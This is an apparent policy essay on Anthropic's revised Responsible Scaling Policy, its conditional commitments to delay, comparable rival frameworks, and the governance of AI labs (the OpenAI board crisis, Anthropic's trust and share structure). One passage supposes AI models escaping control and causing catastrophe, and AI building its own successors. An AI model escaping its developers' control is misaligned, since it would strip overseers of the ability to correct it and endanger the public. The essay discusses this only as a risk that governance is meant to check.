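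Anthropic still had to pause unless a rival's conduct justified continuing, so the company bore the burden of proof. But it had left the safeguards for its higher safety levels largely undefined, so outsiders could not tell in advance what would be enough to avoid a pause.

### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer contains the commitment to pause. The company moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

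The change had the largest effect on future safeguards:

- Protecting model weights from theft by governments, which Williams and Freund identify as the old policy's next security standard, became a recommendation.
- Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at a later threshold, but does not promise to make one itself.
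- The protections against biological weapons that Anthropic had introduced in 2025 remained an unconditional commitment.

Williams and Freund describe the result as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had none. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules have the same outcome when everyone knows exactly what rivals are doing. They differ when nobody knows, because the old rule required Anthropic to stop and the new one allows it to continue.

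Anthropic's main reason was a collective-action problem, in which all developers would gain if they all acted but none gains by acting alone. It argued that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

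Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had expected that reaching a threshold would convince governments and rivals to act, but its tests turned out to be too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory study finished, more powerful models were available.

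Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic chose not to define its higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

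Anthropic says that it introduced its 2025 protections alone and at reasonable cost. Its argument that unilateral safeguards are too expensive concerns later ones, most of which it had never fully specified.

### When Anthropic still has to wait

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

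| | Anthropic in the lead | Competitors have strong safety measures | General upleveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost |
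| **Evidence** | "Clear evidence" about competitors | "Strong evidence" about all of them | "Strong evidence" about one of them |
| **Duty** | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | Make a significant effort to match or exceed the safeguard |
| **Delay** | Yes, until the argument is made or the lead is no longer significant | Yes, until Anthropic has caught up | Not necessarily |

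The first commitment requires Anthropic to use a lead for safety, as a company that feared a race would want the leader to do. But the delay can't last longer than the lead. Suppose Anthropic is 12 months ahead and considers anything above three months significant. If its rivals keep working while it waits, the commitment runs out after nine months, whether or not the model is safe. If it starts only three months ahead, it doesn't have to wait. The policy does not define a significant lead, and American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

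The second commitment covers a close race, but only if every relevant competitor is careful. It no longer applies if even one developer with a highly capable model is careless. If three developers all had this clause and none had yet built strong safeguards, it wouldn't require any of them to go first. Once two had built them, the third would have to follow. The clause could therefore help keep developers in the safer of the two equilibria in a coordination game, but it wouldn't get them there on its own.

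Both duties to delay are harder to trigger than to end. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, but it can resume once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead or, in the second case, once it concludes from its "best efforts" that it has caught up. Anthropic expects that the evidence will often be poor, and when it is, the rules for starting and ending a delay both favour going ahead.

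General upleveling is the commitment most likely to apply in practice, because it covers all models and requires evidence about only one rival. If OpenAI published a cheap and much better way to detect stolen model weights, Anthropic would have to try to match it. A copied safeguard like this makes both companies safer without slowing either much, so it is close to the shallowest form of coordination. Williams and Freund consider the commitment a valuable addition and hope other companies will copy it.

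None of these clauses prevents Anthropic from pausing in other circumstances. The policy has said so explicitly since April 2026, and the current version adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That statement doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it doesn't include a test for deciding when that is the case. In the same passage, he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop it first.

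### When other companies' models become a reason to go ahead

Marginal risk is the risk a developer's model adds to the risk other developers' models already pose. A company can use the idea to justify releasing a dangerous model by arguing that other models already pose the danger.

Whether the argument works depends on the threat. In a hypothetical case, an attacker has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with a poorly guarded model and no chance without one. If two companies sell such models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would not reduce the risk, because the attacker would use the other company's. The marginal risk of each model is therefore zero, although the two companies together are responsible for the whole 4 per cent.

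The danger may instead come from the models themselves. If two companies each have a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 3.96 per cent, and withdrawing one model lowers it to 2 per cent. A rival's carelessness is then almost no excuse, because each company can remove nearly all of the risk it creates. The automated-research threshold is partly about dangers like this one, so an argument that is reasonable for biological weapons may be a poor one for AI that builds its own successors.

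Anthropic requires extra disclosure when it relies on marginal risk. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to other developers, its Risk Report has to cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how far the comparison influenced its assessment
- what benefits it expects from keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier
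- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The policy doesn't explain why, but it is probably because an executive who wants to launch a product can nearly always find a less careful competitor to cite, and the trust has no financial stake in the launch.

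The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role or only a partial one, and the executives who would otherwise have the final say will be the first to consider the question. Anthropic can also redact the published comparison, but must disclose that it has done so.

### Similar clauses at other companies

By the time Anthropic rewrote its policy, its main rivals had conditional clauses of their own. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone uses them, and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. This gives Google DeepMind a great deal of freedom, while Anthropic's policy at least specifies when Anthropic must delay.

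OpenAI added a more detailed clause in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

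These conditions are stricter than they look because OpenAI has to confirm what its rival did before it relaxes anything. If it lacks that information, its duty stays in place, whereas under Anthropic's Appendix A, missing information about rivals removes a duty to delay. But OpenAI compares itself with the careless developer, so if that developer's safeguards are very weak, OpenAI's may be slightly better and still be weak.

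The thresholds in Meta's February 2025 framework depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which is less likely if a rival's model offers the same help.

Anthropic widened its own exception in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their clauses after that, about a year before Anthropic dropped the pause. Conditional restraint therefore already existed in the industry before Version 3.0, although Anthropic went further by changing the default.

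### Three developers near the threshold

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and a third developer, C, will all have models that cross Anthropic's automated-research threshold within three months. Anthropic and OpenAI have good security and monitoring, while C has little of either.

The first commitment does not apply because two competitors are about to reach the same point, so Anthropic is not in the lead. The second does not apply because C can't argue that its risks are contained. If OpenAI has a cheap safeguard that Anthropic lacks, Anthropic must try to match it but can keep training in the meantime. Anthropic must also carry out its own plans for security and for monitoring its AI development. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to C, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report before it can proceed.

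OpenAI would probably not have reached its own Critical threshold, which requires a much larger acceleration than Anthropic's. It therefore needs the safeguards it has set for High models. If it can confirm how careless C is, it may relax those safeguards as long as they remain stronger than C's. C has promised very little, so its framework also allows it to proceed.

In the United States, all three would probably be acting lawfully. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and each has done so. The European Union requires developers to reduce serious risks regardless of what rivals do, so the European Commission could act against C if C sold its model there. The Commission would have much less power over a model that C used only for its own research, which is the main worry at this threshold.

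Small changes to the case give very different results for Anthropic.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay under Appendix A? |
|---|---|
| C has weak safeguards | No |
| C and OpenAI can both show that their risks are contained, and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs | Yes, until it catches up |
| C and OpenAI are equally careful but keep the evidence secret | No |
| C and OpenAI are both well over a year behind | Yes, until it can argue that the risk is contained or its lead shrinks |

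In the first situation, better safeguards at C would make C's own model safer, oblige Anthropic to match its rivals, and remove OpenAI's reason to relax. The third situation is the most frustrating, because all the companies are careful and the clause fails only because they can't prove to one another that they are.

### A threshold met in November 2026

Part of this case has already happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows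 Anthropic to count expected as well as observed progress.

The threshold requires a doubling in speed, a substantial part of which must plausibly come from automation, and the evidence was close to that. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining confidential data and interviewing staff, and found that Anthropic's capabilities had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but warned that this figure was uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, puts the plausible range for the speed-up at about 1.3 to 3 times.

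METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

If Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model imminently, it meets the first of two conditions for "Anthropic in the lead". It would also need clear evidence that no competitor, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is close behind, but the scores of their models suggest the opposite. The second commitment would require strong evidence that all of those competitors can contain their risks. Based on public information, neither commitment would force Anthropic to wait. Zinner reports that the company was still evaluating the implications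 of meeting the threshold.

Anthropic announced a training delay at the end of the month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reported that Amodei called it a proactive step to hold the company to a higher standard of safety. That fits a voluntary pause better than one required by Appendix A.

The same episode shows why rivals would struggle to use a clause like Anthropic's second commitment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could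 give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

His concern is reasonable, but Anthropic's own clause depends on competitors giving "legible demonstrations" that they are careful. If competitors redact as much as Anthropic does, Anthropic will rarely have the strong evidence the clause requires. METR could tell rivals its conclusions without the details, as it has done here, and rivals would then have to decide whether to trust METR.

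### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". But he writes that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

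The text supports him on both points, though the warning was much narrower in 2023 than in 2024. Anthropic did not violate the old policy by replacing it, since the policy allowed revisions. It also didn't use the exception for careless rivals. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the pledge was still untested when the company removed it.

Some critics never believed in the pledge. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, written while OpenAI's framework was still a beta version, argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly. After the change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* described the company as "abandoning its experiment" in voluntary self-government. This critic wants Anthropic to stop building more capable models, but not merely because of the old policy.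 The post argues that a company that stopped for that reason would look as if it had trapped itself by accident and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

The strongest complaint is that Anthropic gave the impression its pledge was binding. Williams and Freund find that many people took it that way and that the company failed to correct them. A public commitment not to train dangerous models is easy to remember, and few people read the footnote containing the exception. Some employees probably relied on the pledge, since Amodei says that many recruits join because of a particular responsible practice. There is much less evidence that rivals relied on it. Other developers copied the framework, but none is known to have slowed down because it expected Anthropic to pause.

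Anthropic's claim that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace is plausible, but Anthropic gives no evidence for it in the policy. In Gan's model, by contrast, a catastrophe becomes less likely when one company nearly stops, partly because its rivals slow down too. But Gan assumes that all developers are equally careful. If the company that stopped were much more careful than the others, the result could be worse than he finds.

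The collective-action problem does not fully explain the rewrite, because the old exception already allowed Anthropic to continue if a careless rival caught up. A better reason is that the old policy discouraged honesty about risk. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a motive not to admit it. If it relied on the exception, it would also have had a motive to describe its own marginal risk as small.

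Anthropic's declaration in November is consistent with this. The company said it had met its most important threshold before it was sure that any existing model had crossed it, and it might have been slower to say so if the declaration had meant a pause. However, it made the declaration in a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Fear of investor lawsuits could explain the admission just as well. Anthropic also still has a motive to understate marginal risk under the new policy, although the board and the trust now have to approve arguments about marginal risk when they are important.

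Critics also argue that conditional clauses let each company use the others as an excuse. The texts support this for Anthropic's duties to delay, since neither duty applies in a close race with one careless developer. They support it less for OpenAI, which must keep its safeguards stronger than those of the developer it points to. Neither company can use the excuse to abandon every safeguard, because OpenAI must still meet that requirement and Anthropic's existing protections do not depend on rivals.

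Williams and Freund viewed version 3.0 negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still consider dropping the pledge a loss. Under the pledge, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal, and pausing would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They think there would not be the same reaction if Anthropic published a Risk Report in which it called the danger unacceptable and then justified going ahead.

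They also suggest unconditional promises that Anthropic could have kept without falling behind its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval for any model above a certain capability. They argue that if the real obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation that binds everyone. Amodei moved in that direction nine months later, when he proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI.

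## Who can overrule a company's leaders

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive normally makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. A safety framework therefore restrains the company only if the chief executive chooses to follow it or someone else has the power to require it.

Directors need more than the legal right to overrule a company's leaders. They can't prevent a model's launch if they only hear about it afterwards, and they may not want to delay it if doing so would cost them a great deal of money.

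| | Who appoints and removes directors | Who can stop a training run or release | What they learn, and when | What they lose by using the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Management; for releases, also the Foundation's safety committee | The committee reviews safety work, but relies on the company for information | The Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares |
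| **Anthropic** | A trust chooses four of seven, one of them with a committee's consent; the founders' vote decides the rest | Management, which answers to the board | Board and trust usually get Risk Reports after executives approve them | Trustees have no financial stake; each founder has shares worth over $21 billion |
| **Google DeepMind** | Alphabet's shareholders, with about half the votes held by its two founders | DeepMind's and Alphabet's management | No independent trust or nonprofit has a right to information | Alphabet has other large businesses to live on |
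| **Meta** | Mark Zuckerberg, through his majority of votes | Zuckerberg | What his staff tell him | Part of his wealth, but not his job |
| **SpaceXAI** | Elon Musk, through his majority of SpaceX's votes | Musk | What his staff tell him | Part of his wealth, but not his job |

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, the nonprofit's board kept control and the investors had no vote. The board's legal duty was to the mission of making AI benefit humanity.

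On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

Nobody had a vote that could reverse the decision. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and heard the news only shortly before the public did. Three days later it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included Sutskever, who had just helped to dismiss Altman.

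The employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if employees left en masse. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

It is hard to tell how much of the revolt was about money, because many employees also admired Altman and the directors had explained almost nothing to them. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't keep the company together without him, because OpenAI's most valuable asset was its staff, who could leave, and Microsoft already had a licence to its technology and the computers to run it.

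A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused their decision. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about safety processes. These accounts can both be right, because directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them will struggle to judge whether a model is safe, even when, as here, the dispute isn't about stopping a particular model.

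A company can bypass an approval body, as Microsoft did in late 2022. It tested a version of Bing in India that used the unreleased GPT-4, without approval from the joint safety board that it and OpenAI had set up to review such launches.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit can do now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, and Microsoft received about 27 per cent.

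OpenAI had originally planned to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both supervise charities and could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to object on several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
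- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

The committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has a more explicit veto over releases than any comparable body at the other four developers. Its power over a model that OpenAI only trains and uses internally is less clear.

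Two features of the new structure make the veto harder to use. First, when the recapitalisation closed, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. Second, a veto could reduce the value of the Foundation's stake, which was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion. If a delayed launch had cut the company's value by 10 per cent, the Foundation would have lost $13 billion, more than half of the $25 billion it had promised to spend on health research and on protecting society from AI risks. By contrast, the three outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 owned no shares in OpenAI.

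OpenAI could also try to renegotiate the conditions. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued in 2024 to stop the change. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it seven months later. The suit produced new evidence about the 2023 dismissal. Sutskever testified that he had earlier sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, drawing largely on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The board had relied on these two senior executives for information that Altman had not given it.

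### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust each choose some of the company's directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share, Class T, which earns no profits. The original plan was for the trustees to elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they have had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

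The trust has places for five trustees, and one place was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the other four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
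- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A lack of safety expertise would matter if the trustees had to judge a disputed test result themselves, but less if they could get a trustworthy outside opinion. Standing up to a chief executive probably depends more on independence and stature than on technical skill.

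If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, they couldn't order him to stop. The prospectus denies the trust any authority over strategy or day-to-day management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The trustees also can't dismiss him directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They have to act through the directors they elect.

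Four of the seven directors could outvote the other three, but the trust doesn't fully control the fourth seat. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust nominates this director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, to appoint or remove one. Zinner confirms that one of the four seats needs extra approval. The trust can therefore replace only three directors on its own. If the fourth sided with Amodei, the trustees would need the committee's consent to replace that director.

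The trust has also been slow to use the rights it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from October, noted that one of the four board seats the trust fills had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

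### When the trust finds out

The trustees would also need to learn about the dangerous model in time. Anthropic has promised to brief them regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. It must also notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops.

Except where marginal risk plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust see a Risk Report only after the executives have approved it and decided what to do about the model. If the trust then uses its power to request an outside review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The comments could therefore arrive up to 37 days after the board and the trust see the report, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to hold the model back while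 it waits. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing these reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, which would make the trust's power much more useful.

A review can still affect the next decision. It might give the trustees technical arguments to take to the directors, and public criticism from an expert could embarrass the company. But a trustee who wanted to stop a launch would have to object based on a briefing, before the outside experts had reported.

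### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that stockholders could change it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The objection was hard to assess because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. The company's charter contained no such override, so loops inferred that the override must be in the agreement.

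A Harvard Law paper discussed by Fortune nevertheless favors Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's. It identifies one key difference, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust. There is a reasonable argument for this override, since the trustees choose one another and have no term limits. Without it, nobody could correct a trust that had become incompetent or fallen under somebody's influence.

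Whether the override weakens the trust depends on who can use the override. If the company needs the votes of thousands of unconnected investors, it will struggle to get them in the middle of a dispute. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. These are the people most likely to support the chief executive, and OpenAI's staff showed that employees can organise in a weekend. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its founders and employees a formal power very similar to the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board.

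An override by founders and employees would still be slower and more public than an ordinary management decision. Employees could also refuse to take part, leaving the trust's decision in place. The outcome would be uncertain because Anthropic attracts many people who care about safety.

### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's November 2026 listing preserved the trust's right to elect directors but gave the founders more power over the other seats. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, while investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, according to loops. Now a single general vote fills all three seats.

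The founders control that vote. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company owned by seven of them holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. The public buys Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of those votes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven founders can control the vote, because they decide by majority.

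If the founders can't reach a majority, their share follows the public's vote. For example, if 70 per cent of Class A votes supported a proposal, 70 per cent of the Class F votes would too. Public shareholders could then decide the matter. The share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

After that, the general vote would belong to ordinary shareholders, but the board would become harder to replace. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, so outsiders couldn't replace them all in one year. It also reports that Anthropic used an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust needs that committee's consent for its fourth director.

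These arrangements protect the founders from investors who want faster releases. Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic after the listing, hold shares without general voting rights. But they supply it with computing power, and suppliers have contractual rights over some of its financing and over what happens if it doesn't pay. Zinner notes that there is no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to press for a release. Still, Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either, and its offer of jobs helped to reverse the board's decision.

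The founders also have a large financial interest in the share price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million Class A shares for Dario Amodei, which may include some options. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, they were worth about $21.8 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares, which would leave Amodei with about $4.4 billion. If delaying a model lowered the share price, the pledge would reduce his personal loss, but the charities he chose would bear the rest.

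The trustees don't have this conflict. They probably have more to lose in reputation, whether they block a model that turns out to be harmless or let a dangerous one through.

### How far the law binds directors

Directors of a public benefit corporation have a duty to balance profits against other interests, but Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A director who makes an informed decision without a conflict of interest satisfies the duty unless no person of sound judgment would have approved the decision.

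Suppose the directors are deciding whether to release a model that would earn $5 billion but might help terrorists. They could release it because they expect it to speed up medical research, or hold it back because they are more worried about the danger. A court would probably accept either choice if the directors had studied the evidence. The duty is therefore better at protecting directors who choose caution than at forcing directors to be cautious.

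Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so someone harmed by a model can't sue Anthropic under this duty, though they might have other legal claims. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the valuation of about $1.5 trillion that The Standard expected, 2 per cent would be $30 billion. Listing reduced the holding needed for a lawsuit from tens of billions of dollars to $2 million, or about 22,500 shares.

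This makes the duty much easier to enforce. A safety campaigner with rich backers could accuse the directors of neglecting the public, but an investor could also accuse them of neglecting profits. The investor's complaint would be difficult to win, since the prospectus warned investors of such costs.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit is costly, according to Head Topics. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only to a limited extent. Both views are consistent with the text of the law, but courts have had very little chance to apply it to a company this large.

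A company can also give up its public benefit status. xAI registered as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. CNBC did not report the change until August 2025, so for more than a year outsiders could have thought xAI still had a public benefit duty.

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is an older example of a guardian without control of the business. When Unilever bought it in 2000, an independent board kept authority over its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever, which as owner could sell the business, then sold the Israeli operation over the board's objections to a local company that wanted to keep selling there. The board sued, but a judge refused to suspend the sale, and the two sides later settled.

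### Control by one person or a parent company

Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, and Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026. Either could order a six-month delay without convincing a trust. Other shareholders could complain or sell their shares, but they couldn't replace him.

Zuckerberg has shown that he can accept large losses for a cause he believes in. Since 2020 Meta has lost more than $60 billion on virtual and augmented reality. Many investors objected, and the share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, but he kept his job and kept investing. A chief executive with the same control and a strong fear of AI disasters could be very cautious even if investors objected to the losses.

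A controlling shareholder who is not afraid of the risks and wants to race can ignore directors who want to wait, just as Zuckerberg ignored investors who wanted to save money. If he is wrong, nobody inside the company can correct his mistake, and staff who know this may stop bringing him bad news.

Elon Musk's company, xAI, provides some evidence against relying on one worried leader. Musk has the power to act on his fears about AI, yet xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and didn't publish a model card until the following month. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission. xAI may still have run its safety tests, but a leader who wanted to reassure rivals could easily have published the results before the release.

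Concentrated control also affects promises between companies. Zuckerberg could quickly promise a rival that Meta would slow down, and could make sure that it did, but he could also quickly change his mind. A promise that a board has to approve takes longer to make but may also be harder to withdraw, so a rival has more reason to rely on it.

Demis Hassabis has less freedom because Google DeepMind is part of a larger company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board. DeepMind then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to speed up AI development.

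Hassabis says he would support a joint pause, and he may mean it, but Alphabet would make the decision. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholder votes. Advertising income would cushion Alphabet during a pause, but much of that income depends on Google search, which a rival's AI could replace.

### Employees as a check

Employees have some advantages over directors. They see a model before its release, understand the tests, and are hard to replace. The revolt at OpenAI showed how much power they have when they act together, though they used it to restore a chief executive.

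In 2018, staff protests led Google not to renew Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract, and some resigned. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. The contract was worth very little to a company of Google's size, so giving it up cost far less than delaying a frontier model would.

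Individual resignations have achieved less. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning reached the public, but it named no launch that either company then stopped. Resignations can also weaken internal opposition, because the people who care most about safety leave and those who remain are more comfortable with the company's direction.

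Former employees can warn others only if they are free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach, refused even though he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements and let them keep their shares.

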